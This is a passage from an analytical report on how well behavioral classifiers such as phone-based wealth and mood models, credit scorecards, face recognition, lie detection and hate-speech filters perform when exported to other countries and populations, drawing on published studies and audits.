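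The same method worked in Afghanistan once Blumenstock had refitted it to local survey answers, so Afghan phone records must contain enough information to predict wealth. But the relation between phone use and wealth did not carry over. One possible reason is the "missed call", in which someone rings and hangs up so that the other person will call back and pay. In many countries, the person who receives missed calls is usually the richer of the two. Where the custom doesn't exist, a model that had learned it would misread ordinary unanswered calls.

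Some of the loss may come from differences between the two samples other than national customs. The Rwandans came from every district, at a time when only about 10 percent of the population used the network. The Afghans were all male heads of household in two provinces, six years later. Blumenstock also calculated the wealth index separately in each country, so the same possessions could produce different scores. A buyer would often face several such differences at once, but the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

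Models that estimate wealth from satellite images have carried over much better. In African countries left out of training, they explained about 70 percent of the variation in wealth among villages. But they estimate village averages, and a metal roof or paved road probably indicates wealth more consistently than a calling habit does.

### Why the same method looks better in some countries

Accuracy at home also depends on who is in the sample. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, trained and tested separate wealth models in four countries, using the same procedure in each:

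| Country | People in the sample | Number | Correlation with actual wealth |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Afghanistan | Rural households in one province | 528 | 0.20 |
| Malawi | Residents of the five largest cities | 5,469 | 0.42 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | National sample | 773 | 0.44 |
| Togo | National sample | 4,345 | 0.59 |

Each model in this study was used only in the country where it was built, yet the correlation in Togo was about three times that in Afghanistan. Much of the difference probably comes from how varied the samples were. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlations were 0.44 to 0.60 nationwide, but 0.33 to 0.51 among only city dwellers and 0.32 to 0.37 among only rural people.

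A correlation can fall in this way even if the model's errors stay the same size. Suppose the variance of wealth across a country is 100, and a model explains 36 of it and leaves 64 unexplained. The correlation is the square root of 36/100, or 0.6. Wealth varies less within a single rural province, so the explained part might shrink to 9 while the unexplained part stays at 64. The correlation would then be the square root of 9/73, or about 0.35. A seller who tested the model nationwide could accurately report 0.6, but a buyer who used it only in that province would get 0.35, even if phone use were related to wealth in the same way there.

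Accuracy also depends on the trait being predicted. Phone data predicted assets better than consumption. Correlations were between 0.09 and 0.54 for consumption, no higher than 0.17 for food security, and no higher than 0.23 for mental health. Possessions change more slowly than hunger or distress, and people can list them.

Aiken and colleagues also found that accuracy rose quickly until they had surveyed 1,000 to 2,000 people, and more slowly after that. An aid agency can therefore build a reasonable local model with a modest survey and has little reason to import one, but a security agency can't collect its labels by survey.

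### Mood, activities and company

Three studies of university students tested traits that change from hour to hour. An app on the students' phones recorded movement, WiFi signals, screen use and the kinds of apps they opened. It also regularly asked what they were doing, whom they were with and how they felt, and the answers served as labels. Because the studies used the same app and procedures in every country, they avoided many of the differences that complicate the comparison between Rwanda and Afghanistan.

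Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, tried to tell negative moods from neutral or positive ones among 678 students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the United Kingdom. They trained some models without any data from the students used for testing, and partly personalized others by including half of each test student's own reports in the training data.

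| Mood model | AUC in the country where it was trained | Average AUC in other countries |
|---|---:|---:|
| No data from the test students | 0.41–0.62 | 0.46–0.55 |
| Half of each test student's reports in training | 0.78–0.98 | 0.66–0.73 |

The personalized models' scores fell from 0.78–0.98 at home to 0.66–0.73 abroad. Models without personal data averaged 0.51 at home, which is about chance, and according to the paper's results section they did about equally badly everywhere. The paper's introduction describes a larger drop, to 0.46–0.55, but it compares personalized models at home with non-personalized models abroad.

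Even that loss is hard to interpret. Data from other students in the same country hadn't helped the models with newcomers, so it is unclear why replacing it with foreign data hurt so much once the test students' own reports were included. The home results may also be too high. The researchers chose each student's training reports without regard to time, so a model could be trained on a student's 3 p.m. report and tested on the one from 4 p.m. It could then score well by detecting that both reports came from the same bad afternoon.

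A mood model can be personalized using a student's earlier moods, but a threat model can't be personalized in the same way, because an agency that had confirmed labels for a suspect would already know whether that person was a member. The relevant results for judging exported threat models are therefore those for people the model has never seen.

By that standard, models of daily activities traveled well. Assi, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Daily Activities, Country-Level Diversity, and Smartphone Sensing*, trained models to recognize 12 activities, such as sleeping, studying, eating and shopping, among 637 students in five of the countries. Mäder, Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez (2024), in *Learning About Social Context from Smartphone Data*, used data from the same five countries to infer whether a student was alone. These are the AUCs for students whose data the models had not seen:

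| Test country | Activity: local model | Activity: model from the other four countries | Alone or not: local model | Alone or not: best model from one other country |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Denmark | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Italy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mongolia | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Paraguay | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| United Kingdom | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

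For activities, the imported model was worse than the local one by more than two points only in Italy, and it was better in Denmark. A model trained only on Italians did even better, with an AUC of 0.69 in Denmark, 0.67 in the United Kingdom and 0.62 in both Mongolia and Paraguay, matching or beating the local model in all four countries. Italy had supplied by far the most data, while the Danish and Paraguayan models were trained on little. A buyer would see the Italian model's 0.62 in Paraguay as a loss compared with its 0.71 in Italy, but as a small gain over the Paraguayan model's 0.59.

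Models that predict whether someone is alone did worse abroad. Those trained on data from a single foreign country had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.63, compared with 0.67 to 0.76 for local models. Training on four foreign countries reduced the gap to about 3 points in Denmark and the United Kingdom, but it was still almost 13 points in Mongolia.

Students were alone in 69 percent of British reports and 25 percent of Mongolian ones. That difference in base rates would lower precision in Mongolia even if nothing else changed. With a detection rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent in both countries, a prediction that a student was alone would be correct 84 percent of the time in Britain and 43 percent in Mongolia.

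### What the tasks that carried over have in common

Phones record some activities directly. In all five countries, the best predictors of walking were step counts or the phone's own detection of movement on foot. Sleep and classes follow daily and weekly schedules in most places. Other activities show up in phone data differently depending on local habits. For example, health and fitness app use was the best predictor of sport in Italy, Denmark and the United Kingdom, but was not among the leading predictors in Mongolia or Paraguay.

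Being alone leaves a less direct trace. More than 60 percent of the Mongolian reports came from students who were with their families, so someone whose phone is at home in the evening probably has company in Ulaanbaatar but is alone in London. Wealth also leaves an indirect trace, because its effect on phone use depends on prices and customs. Mood left too weak a trace for a model to recognize it in people it wasn't trained on, even in the same country. This explanation fits the results, but none of the three studies tested it by comparing direct and indirect traces of the same behavior.

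Geography explains less about how well a model transfers. The Italian activity model did better in Denmark and the United Kingdom than in Mongolia and Paraguay, and the personalized Italian mood model showed a similar pattern. But the British model for predicting whether someone was alone had an AUC of 0.54 in Denmark and 0.62 in Paraguay, so a buyer can't assume that a model from a neighboring country will work better than one from another continent.

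All three studies recruited students, used mostly the same data and took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many participants were stuck at home. Some national samples were also tiny. Only 17 Danes provided enough data for the study by Mäder and colleagues, and the AUC of the local Paraguayan model had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs, so small differences involving these two countries mean little.

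Phones can't detect membership of an armed group as directly as they count steps. A model has to infer it from habits such as changing SIM cards or traveling between cities, but other people do these things for other reasons. The results for wealth and company are therefore a better guide to how threat models perform in another country than the results for daily activities.

### How lenders build a scorecard

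Lenders have used behavioral classifiers for decades, usually as scorecards that add up points for facts about an applicant. To build one, a lender collects records of past borrowers and decides what counts as default, such as being 90 days late within the first year. It then compares how common each fact was among borrowers who repaid and those who defaulted.

The points can follow the logarithmic rule described earlier for signs of gang membership. If a lender wants every 20 points to double the odds that someone will repay, a fact that is twice as common among repayers as among defaulters earns 20 points. Keeping the same phone number for two years would earn that many if 60 percent of repayers and 30 percent of defaulters had done so. Because the facts about a borrower overlap, lenders usually estimate the points together by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no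 outcomes. They then set the total so that, for example, 600 points means 30 repayers for every defaulter.

Both parts of this calculation can go wrong in another market. If economic conditions there are worse, 600 points might mean only 10 repayers per defaulter, so the default rate at that score would be 9 percent instead of 3. If only the overall odds of repayment have changed, the lender can correct for this by requiring about 32 more points for the same loan. But if people in the new market often switch numbers to get cheaper calls, 40 percent of repayers and 40 percent of defaulters might have a long-held number. Having one should then earn no points. Changing the cut-off won't fix this, because an imported scorecard would still treat everyone with an old number as having twice the odds of repaying that they really have.

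Credit records also differ between countries. Some countries' credit bureaus record on-time payments, while others record mainly missed ones, so an empty file can mean either that someone has never borrowed or that they have always paid. The definition of default varies with the loan, since being a month late is more serious for a four-week phone loan than for a mortgage.

For these reasons, lenders normally recalibrate or rebuild a scorecard for each market. They can do this because repayment provides a steady supply of labels. A company that makes four-week loans learns within a couple of months how its first borrowers behaved, and each mistake costs it a known amount of money. A security agency may not learn for years, or ever, that it was wrong about someone.

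### Borrowers without a local credit history

People who have never had a bank loan have no repayment record to score, so some lenders use their phone records instead. Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment*, matched call records to loan outcomes in a middle-income South American country. The 20% of borrowers whose phone use indicated the highest risk were 2.8 times as likely to default as the 20% with the lowest.

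That is useful to a lender, though it says little about any one borrower. If 5 percent of the safest fifth defaulted, 14 percent of the riskiest fifth would, so 86 percent of the riskiest fifth would still repay. A lender can cover such errors with a higher interest rate, but nothing similar compensates people whom a threat model wrongly flags. The study shows that phone records can predict repayment in one country, but it didn't test whether the fitted model would work elsewhere. Lenders rarely publish tests of an unchanged credit model in a second country, because their data and models are commercial secrets.

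Psychometric scoring replaces records with a questionnaire about attitudes, reasoning and business skills. The Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, which grew out of research at Harvard, offered such tests to lenders in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Arráiz, Bruhn and Stucchi evaluated its use by a Peruvian bank in 2017. They found that the test could reduce the risk of lending to entrepreneurs with a credit history, and could help the bank lend to those without one at no greater risk.

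A questionnaire may not carry over to another country, even though everyone answers the same questions. People in some countries choose "strongly agree" more readily than people in others, and a translated question may have a different tone. Applicants also know that a loan depends on their answers. The Peruvian results therefore support using the test in Peru, but a lender elsewhere would still need to compare answers with repayment among its own borrowers.

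Migrants raise a related problem, because their credit records usually don't follow them across the border. In a 2007 report to Congress on credit scoring, the US Federal Reserve found that recent immigrants' scores were somewhat lower than their later repayment justified. Their short credit histories made them look like young Americans, who default more often. This is a measured case of concept shift, in which the same short record implies a lower risk for a 40-year-old who has just arrived than for a 20-year-old.

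Some companies try to solve this by transferring credit records between countries. Nova Credit, an American firm, obtains a newcomer's credit report from their home country and converts it into a form that US lenders can use. American Express began accepting these reports in 2019. Lenders still need to test how well the converted reports predict repayment after a move, because migrants may repay differently from people with the same record who stay home. Moving can change someone's income, expenses and family support all at once.

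### Applicants whom the lender refused

Even good repayment data covers only the people who received loans. Suppose a lender imports a scorecard and uses it on 1,000 applicants. The lender approves 600, and 30 of them (5 percent) default. It refuses the other 400 and never learns whether they would have repaid.

| | If the scorecard works | If the scorecard is useless |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defaults among the 600 approved | 30 | 30 |
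| Defaults there would have been among the 400 refused | 100 | 20 |
| Default rate the lender sees | 5% | 5% |

In the second case, the refused applicants were exactly as safe as the approved ones, and the lender turned away 380 good customers. The lender's accounts look the same in both cases, so a low default rate can't show that the scorecard separates safe applicants from risky ones.

Lenders fill this gap with methods known as reject inference. Some lenders assume that refused applicants would have defaulted at the rate their scores predict, but this can't show whether the scores are accurate. Others check whether refused applicants repaid loans they later got elsewhere, although other lenders may have approved only the safest of them. The most reliable method is to approve a few applicants at random from those the scorecard would refuse. If this lender did so for 40 of the 400, it would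 expect about 10 defaults in the first case and 2 in the second. It would lose some money on those loans but learn whether its scorecard works.

The seller's data also leaves out people who were never given loans. If a bank in the source country lent only to people with payslips, it has no repayment records for market traders, and its own tests can't show how well its scorecard rates them. The scorecard may therefore be used on informal workers for the first time after it is sold, in a country where they are most of the applicants. Security agencies create a similar gap when they investigate only the people a model flags, because they don't find out how many members of the group they are looking for had low scores.

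### People who change their behavior to suit the score

Borrowers have a reason to learn what raises their score. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, report that manipulation became common as phone-based lending spread. They cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five main reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts.

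To measure the effect, the researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app modeled on digital lenders' apps. It collected more than 1,000 features of phone use over about 16 weeks. Financial rules prevented the team from making real loans, so the app paid people based on its inferences about them.

In the first weeks of the experiment, payment didn't depend on behavior, so the data showed how each person normally used the phone. In other weeks, the app offered randomly chosen rewards for single behaviors, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call or 3 for each text sent. The responses showed how easily people could change each habit. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Simple averages were easier to change than complicated measures, such as how much the length of a person's calls varied.

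The team then tested scoring rules based on three behaviors. People could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10 at the time, if the app classified them as, for example, high-income or intelligent. The team showed only some participants how the rule worked. When people knew the rule, standard machine-learning models performed 23 percent worse on average, while a rule designed to withstand manipulation performed only about 8 percent worse.

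That second rule is based on a simple model of gaming. Suppose a rule gives someone b points for each unit of a behavior, and changing the behavior by m units takes (c/2) × m² in effort. The change earns them b × m points, and the points minus the effort are greatest when m = b/c. People will therefore change a behavior more if the rule gives it more weight or if it is easier to change.

The score becomes less accurate when people change their behavior by different amounts. If everyone changed by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the lender could subtract the increase. But with b = 2, someone whose cost is 1 makes 2 extra calls, while someone whose cost is 0.1 makes 20, so the score partly measures how easily each person can game it. Björkegren and colleagues therefore choose the weights that minimize error after people have responded, which shifts weight toward behaviors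 that are costly to change.

This protection can make a rule look worse in an ordinary test. In one of their simulations, the standard model had an average squared error of 0.27 when nobody gamed it and 3,961 when people did. The robust rule had an error of 9.2 without gaming and 1.9 with it. A buyer who compared the two on historical records would choose the standard model, which fails badly once people learn how it works. In the same simulation, periodic retraining, the usual remedy, eventually reached almost the same error as the robust rule, but the error was still 626 after the first round.

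The Kenyan percentages don't apply directly to loans or security. The three-behavior rule for income explained only about 2 percent of the variation before anyone tried to game it, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a rule than of how accurate such rules are. The researchers had also discussed with participants how to change each behavior, which made gaming easier than it would be for an ordinary borrower. But the prize was small, and someone avoiding arrest would go to much more trouble than someone hoping for $10. An armed group can also tell all its members what to change.

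How easily people can fake a behavior also differs between countries, which makes protection against gaming hard to export. In Nairobi, incoming calls were a relatively safe signal because people had to persuade others to call them. Where calls are free or families share several phones, anyone could produce dozens of incoming calls in an afternoon. A rule weighted by how hard each behavior was to fake in Kenya would then rely most on a behavior that people in the new country can easily fake.

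## Do face recognition and automated reading of intent carry over to other populations?

Suppliers of surveillance systems often sell face recognition together with software that is meant to detect deceit, anger or hostile intent from someone's face, voice or words. Face recognition estimates whether two images show the same person, which is the easiest kind of inference to check. No document records what a traveler was feeling or planning, so tests of the other software rely on role play, confessions or other people's opinions.

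Face recognition identifies people rather than classifying their behavior, but it often determines whose records a behavioral classifier scores. Researchers have also measured its errors across populations in unusual detail.

### How one threshold produces many error rates

A face recognition algorithm turns each photo into a list of numbers called a template. To compare two photos, it computes a similarity score from their templates and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that result in a match.

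Pairs of strangers from one population may get higher similarity scores than pairs from another, for example because the developer trained the algorithm on few faces like theirs. Even a small difference matters, because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the scores. Suppose that scores for pairs of strangers in the source population follow a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 60 is then four standard deviations above the average, and about 1 pair in 32,000 reaches it. If the target population has an average of 30 and the same standard deviation, the threshold is only three standard deviations above the average. About 1 pair in 740 then reaches it, so false matches are about 43 times as common.

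Searching a database multiplies the problem, since the algorithm has to reject everyone in it. If m is the false-match rate and N is the number of photos, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − m)^N

With 500 photos, that chance is 1.6 percent in the source population and 49 percent in the target population.

The number of false matches also depends on the mix of people in the database. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an invented example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false-match rate is 1 in 100,000 among women and 1 in 10 million among men, and no one is falsely matched to a person of the other sex. A thousand searches for women who aren't in the database would then produce about 200 false matches, compared with 8 for a thousand men who aren't in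 it, although women make up only a fifth of the database. Some algorithms don't compare the photo with every entry separately, so their search errors can't be calculated this way and have to be tested.

A system normally applies one threshold to everyone because it cannot adjust the threshold for each face. Developers often recommend the threshold after internal trials, and NIST warns that the people in those trials may differ from the people the buyer will search.

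### NIST's measurements by region of birth

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) examined 189 algorithms using photos of people from 24 countries. NIST chose countries with little long-distance immigration so that country of birth could stand in for ethnicity. When each algorithm used the same threshold for everyone, false-match rates commonly differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. They were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans.

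Several algorithms from China were an exception, with low false-match rates for East Asian faces. O'Toole's *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* had earlier reported a similar pattern. At the low false-match rates that security work requires, a combination of eight Western algorithms recognized white faces more accurately than East Asian ones, and a combination of five East Asian algorithms did the reverse. Differences in training photos are the likely cause, although developers rarely disclose what they trained on. A buyer in Kenya or Nigeria choosing between European and Chinese products may find that neither has this advantage on local faces.

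Accuracy has improved greatly since 2019, but most leading algorithms still distribute their errors unevenly. NIST illustrates this with an algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics. Its threshold had a nominal false-match rate of about 1 in 33,000. These are the rates for pairs of strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth:

| People compared | False-match rate |
|---|---:|
| Polish men aged 20–35 | 1 in 16,000 |
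| Kenyan women aged 20 or younger | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

The false match rate for older Nigerian women is more than 200 times the rate for young Polish men and about 460 times the nominal rate. Poor photography can't explain this, because the images were well-lit frontal portraits. Bad photos mainly cause the opposite error, in which the algorithm fails to recognize someone.

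How much false alarm rates differ between populations depends heavily on the algorithm. In NIST's database searches, each algorithm's threshold was set so that Eastern European women had a false alarm in 0.2 percent of searches. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or roughly 40 percent. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold gap arose because the database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. Dividing by that ratio leaves a gap of about 60-fold per comparison, which a buyer should expect even with a different database.

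### What British police learned about imported algorithms

British police forces have bought face recognition algorithms from Germany, Japan and Israel, and the government has published tests of them on local faces. These are the best-documented cases of exported face recognition, although Britain is wealthy, with good cameras and a national measurement laboratory.

In an early trial, London's Metropolitan Police used software from the Japanese company NEC to look for wanted people in crowds. Researchers from the University of Essex could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct, a result Police Professional reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. The force preferred to divide the errors by all the faces it had scanned, which gave an error rate of about 1 in 1,000. The figures differ so much because the first measures precision and the second is close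 to a false-alarm rate.

South Wales Police lost the *Bridges* case partly because it had failed to check its software for bias. The force and the Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) test the NEC algorithm. According to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, they already knew that the algorithm did well in NIST's tests but wanted to find out how it performed in police use.

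The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested software from the German company Cognitec that police across the UK use to search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, in a database of about 180,000 custody photos. When NPL set no minimum similarity score and asked only for the most similar face, the software found the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

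That near-perfect result covers only people who were in the database. For people who weren't, the software returned a false match at a threshold of 0.8 in 0.04 percent of searches for white volunteers, 4.0 percent for Asian volunteers and 5.5 percent for Black volunteers. The rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software missed 13 percent of Black volunteers who were in the database, 9 percent of white ones and 2 percent of Asian ones.

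The real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, so at the same threshold it would offer many more chances of a false match. A false match puts at risk someone whose old custody photo resembles the person in the crime-scene image. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* mentions a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

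Police chiefs had responded to the bias by ordering a higher threshold, which cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 percent. They reversed the order the next month after forces complained of losing leads, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Those percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were correct. In NPL's test, the software still found 92 percent of the people at a threshold that eliminated false matches, but the test photos were clearer than most doorbell or CCTV images.

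The Home Office relies on trained operators and investigators to catch false matches, and the government has bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Human checks have been less dependable than that policy assumes. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only a year earlier. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator before.

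### One product, two tests in Essex

Essex Police began scanning crowds in August 2024 with software from Corsight, an Israeli company according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. During procurement, the supplier offered results from a 2022 US Department of Homeland Security study as evidence on equality, according to an impact assessment by Essex Police (2026). The force also planned to use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to equalize false alarms. Campaigners pointed out that this figure came from NPL's test of the NEC algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Each developer has its own scale for similarity scores, so a threshold for one product can't be applied to another.

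Two local tests followed. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff in 2022. With a watchlist of 180,000 photos, the results were:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarms, all volunteers | White volunteers | Black women |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
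| 40 | 95.4% | 2.93% | 0.30% | 10.24% |
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 0.12% | 5.02% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 0.00% | 2.67% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.00% | 0.83% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.33% |

Police watchlists are much shorter, so NPL divided the false-alarm rates by 10 to estimate them for a list of 18,000. At a threshold of 50, the estimated average rate is 1 in 1,900, well below the police guideline's limit of 1 in 1,000, but the rate for Black women is about 1 in 375, which exceeds it.

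NPL judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55, which Essex used, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But only seven false alarms occurred at that setting, and the published rates imply that five of them came from one Black woman, whom the software misidentified on about half of her walks. Seven false alarms are too few to show that the groups have equal rates. For a list of 18,000, the estimated false alarm rate for Black women is about 1 in 1,200, which is barely within the guideline and very uncertain.

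University of Cambridge researchers tested the system on the street in Chelmsford by having 188 actors walk past working police vans. At the same threshold of 55, the system recognized 50.7 percent of those on the watchlist, compared with 89 percent in NPL's test. Both tests took place in Britain, so differences in cameras, lighting, crowds or software versions can matter as much as a change of population. Within NPL's test, detection ranged from 84 percent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 percent on another in Piccadilly Circus, a slightly wider range than between ethnic and gender groups.

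The Cambridge team also found that the system recognized Black participants significantly more often than others. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people it misidentified were Black, though only a quarter of the participants were. If errors had been unrelated to ethnicity, at least four of the six would have been Black about 4 percent of the time. Both findings could arise if the software gives higher similarity scores to Black faces in general, which would raise both correct and false matches.

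Essex Police paused the system and asked Corsight to improve it. In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force concluded that a threshold of 55 was equitable, citing both studies, expert advice and its own records of earlier deployments. Those records cover only people who triggered an alert, so they can't show which wanted people walked past unrecognized. The Cambridge test found the largest failure in these missed identifications.

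Deployments resumed in April 2026, and Corsight has since announced 353,000 scans without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At NPL's average rate, that many scans against a watchlist of 1,800 would produce about six false matches. The difference may be due to the improved software or to the crowd, since Essex is overwhelmingly white and NPL's volunteers included many Black and Asian people. The Essex results are therefore little evidence of how the system would perform in Lagos.

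### Deployments without local figures

Many other importing countries have published nothing comparable. Uganda's police bought a face recognition camera network from the Chinese company Huawei. Zimbabwe made an agreement with CloudWalk, another Chinese company, which reportedly hoped to use Zimbabwean photos to improve its recognition of darker faces. Neither government has published error rates for its own population, and none have appeared for the Malian platform described earlier.

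A correct face match can still lead police to the wrong person. In 2019, police in Buenos Aires held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days after the city's face recognition software, reportedly from the Russian company NtechLab, matched him to a wanted list. The list contained his identity number in place of another man's. A test of the algorithm alone would have counted the match as correct, because the mistake was in the list.

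### Reading emotion from a face

Software that infers emotion uses the same cameras as face recognition, but there is no reliable record of what a person felt to check its output against. In 2018 Lauren Rhue compared two commercial products on about 400 photos of American professional basketball players. Face++, a Chinese product, rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to a similar degree. Microsoft's software rated Black players as more contemptuous. The comparison couldn't establish what any player felt, but it showed that both products' ratings differed by race, though on different emotions.

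Even a shared label for an expression wouldn't make it a reliable sign of emotion. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed research on facial expressions in 2019 and found that people scowl well under half of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Expressions also vary between cultures and situations. Software may therefore detect scowls accurately in every country and still be wrong about whether people are angry.

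### Lie detectors trained in another culture

Researchers can be sure which statements are deceptive if they instruct people to lie. In 2014 Verónica Pérez-Rosas and Rada Mihalcea collected true and false statements from people in the United States, India and Mexico about abortion, the death penalty and their best friends. They trained classifiers within each culture and also tried using data from one culture to classify statements from another, through either machine translation or counts of broad word categories. Their classifiers were about 60 to 70 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

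These results show that some information about lying carries over to other countries, but also that the classifiers were only slightly better than guessing at home. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 65 percent at home to 57 percent abroad loses more than half of its 15-point advantage over guessing, although a seller could describe the change as a drop of 8 points.

Some signs of lying may even reverse across cultures. In 2017, Taylor, Larner and colleagues compared true and false statements from 320 people of four cultural backgrounds. White British and other white European participants used fewer first-person pronouns when they lied, a pattern that earlier research had treated as a sign of deception. Black African and South Asian participants used more of them. Details about sights and sounds showed a similar reversal. Under this kind of concept shift, a detector that learned the European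 pattern would rate honest people from the other groups as more suspicious than liars.

In 2021, Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues examined 11 deception datasets from six countries. They found indications that the use of pronouns and emotional language in lies depends on culture, and concluded that no single method could handle every language and culture. This comparison can't fully separate culture from other differences, because the datasets also differ in topic and in how researchers collected the lies.

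People don't provide a reliable standard either. In a 1990 study, American and Jordanian students detected lies slightly better than chance within their own culture but not across cultures. A later study by two of the same researchers, Bond and Atoum, found some success across cultures. People without special aids correctly judge truth and lies 54 percent of the time, averaged over about 200 experiments.

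### Behavior screening at airports and borders

From 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran a national program called SPOT, in which officers watched airport passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception. Officers mentally added up points for these signs and referred anyone above a threshold for extra screening, which made SPOT a behavioral classifier run by people.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2010 on the airports that had used SPOT since 2004. By August 2008, officers had referred about 152,000 passengers for extra screening, which led to 1,083 arrests, or 0.7 percent of referrals. The arrests were for reasons such as immigration status, outstanding warrants and false documents, not terrorism. The GAO also found that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through SPOT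 airports 23 times in total. It is unclear whether any of them showed the listed signs, so these cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

The Department of Homeland Security defended the program with a 2011 study in which SPOT was about nine times as likely as random selection to find a high-risk passenger, meaning someone who had a prohibited item or a false document, or whom police arrested. In 2013 the GAO criticized the study's data and noted that officers knew which passengers had been picked at random, which could have affected how carefully they checked them. It recommended limiting the program's funding. In 2017 the GAO examined the 36 signs on TSA's revised list and found valid evidence for only 8. It found that 175 of the 178 sources TSA had cited didn't provide valid evidence.

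The referral rates also varied widely between airports. Passengers may have differed, but the GAO couldn't rule out that officers interpreted the same list of signs differently. A country that adopted the list wouldn't know how American officers had applied it.

The European Union funded an automated version called iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019, with pilots planned in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. An animated border guard questioned travelers while software analyzed small facial movements for deceit. In the developers' main published experiment, 32 people played honest or dishonest travelers, and the software was right about 75 percent of the time. With so few people, its true accuracy for similar volunteers could plausibly be from 58 to 87 percent.

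Liars would also be much rarer at a border than they were in the experiment. Suppose 1 traveler in 1,000 is hiding something serious, and the software flags 75 percent of those people and 25 percent of everyone else. Only about 1 in 330 flagged travelers would then be hiding anything serious. When a journalist from The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019 and answered honestly, it classified 4 of 16 answers as lies. That is close to what we would expect from the experiment, though one person's experience can't establish an error rate.

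Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents. The EU's courts let him see some of them but allowed the funding agency to withhold much of the technical material to protect the developers' commercial interests. The pilots have produced no public error rates by nationality, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the software treated nervous people of different nationalities, such as Syrians and Latvians, alike.

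### Hostile speech in another language or dialect

Anyone can read a post, so a tester of a classifier for hateful or extremist posts can at least ask several people to label the same one, but they often disagree. In a 2024 study, Lee, Jung and colleagues had people in Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States label 1,580 English posts. The majority judgment was the same in all five countries for only 56 percent of the posts. A classifier that perfectly reproduces American judgments would therefore make many mistakes by Singaporean standards, even without translation.

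Dialects cause a similar problem within one country. Sap, Card and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used American datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. Nozza showed in 2021 that models with no training examples in a language misclassified its common swear words. Spanish and Italian speakers often use words that literally insult women to express surprise or frustration, and the models classified this usage as hatred of women.

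The best evidence from a large deployment comes from an independent review of how Meta moderated posts about the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, which the consultancy BSR published in September 2022. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and its automatic systems flagged potentially violating Arabic posts at much higher rates than Hebrew ones. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

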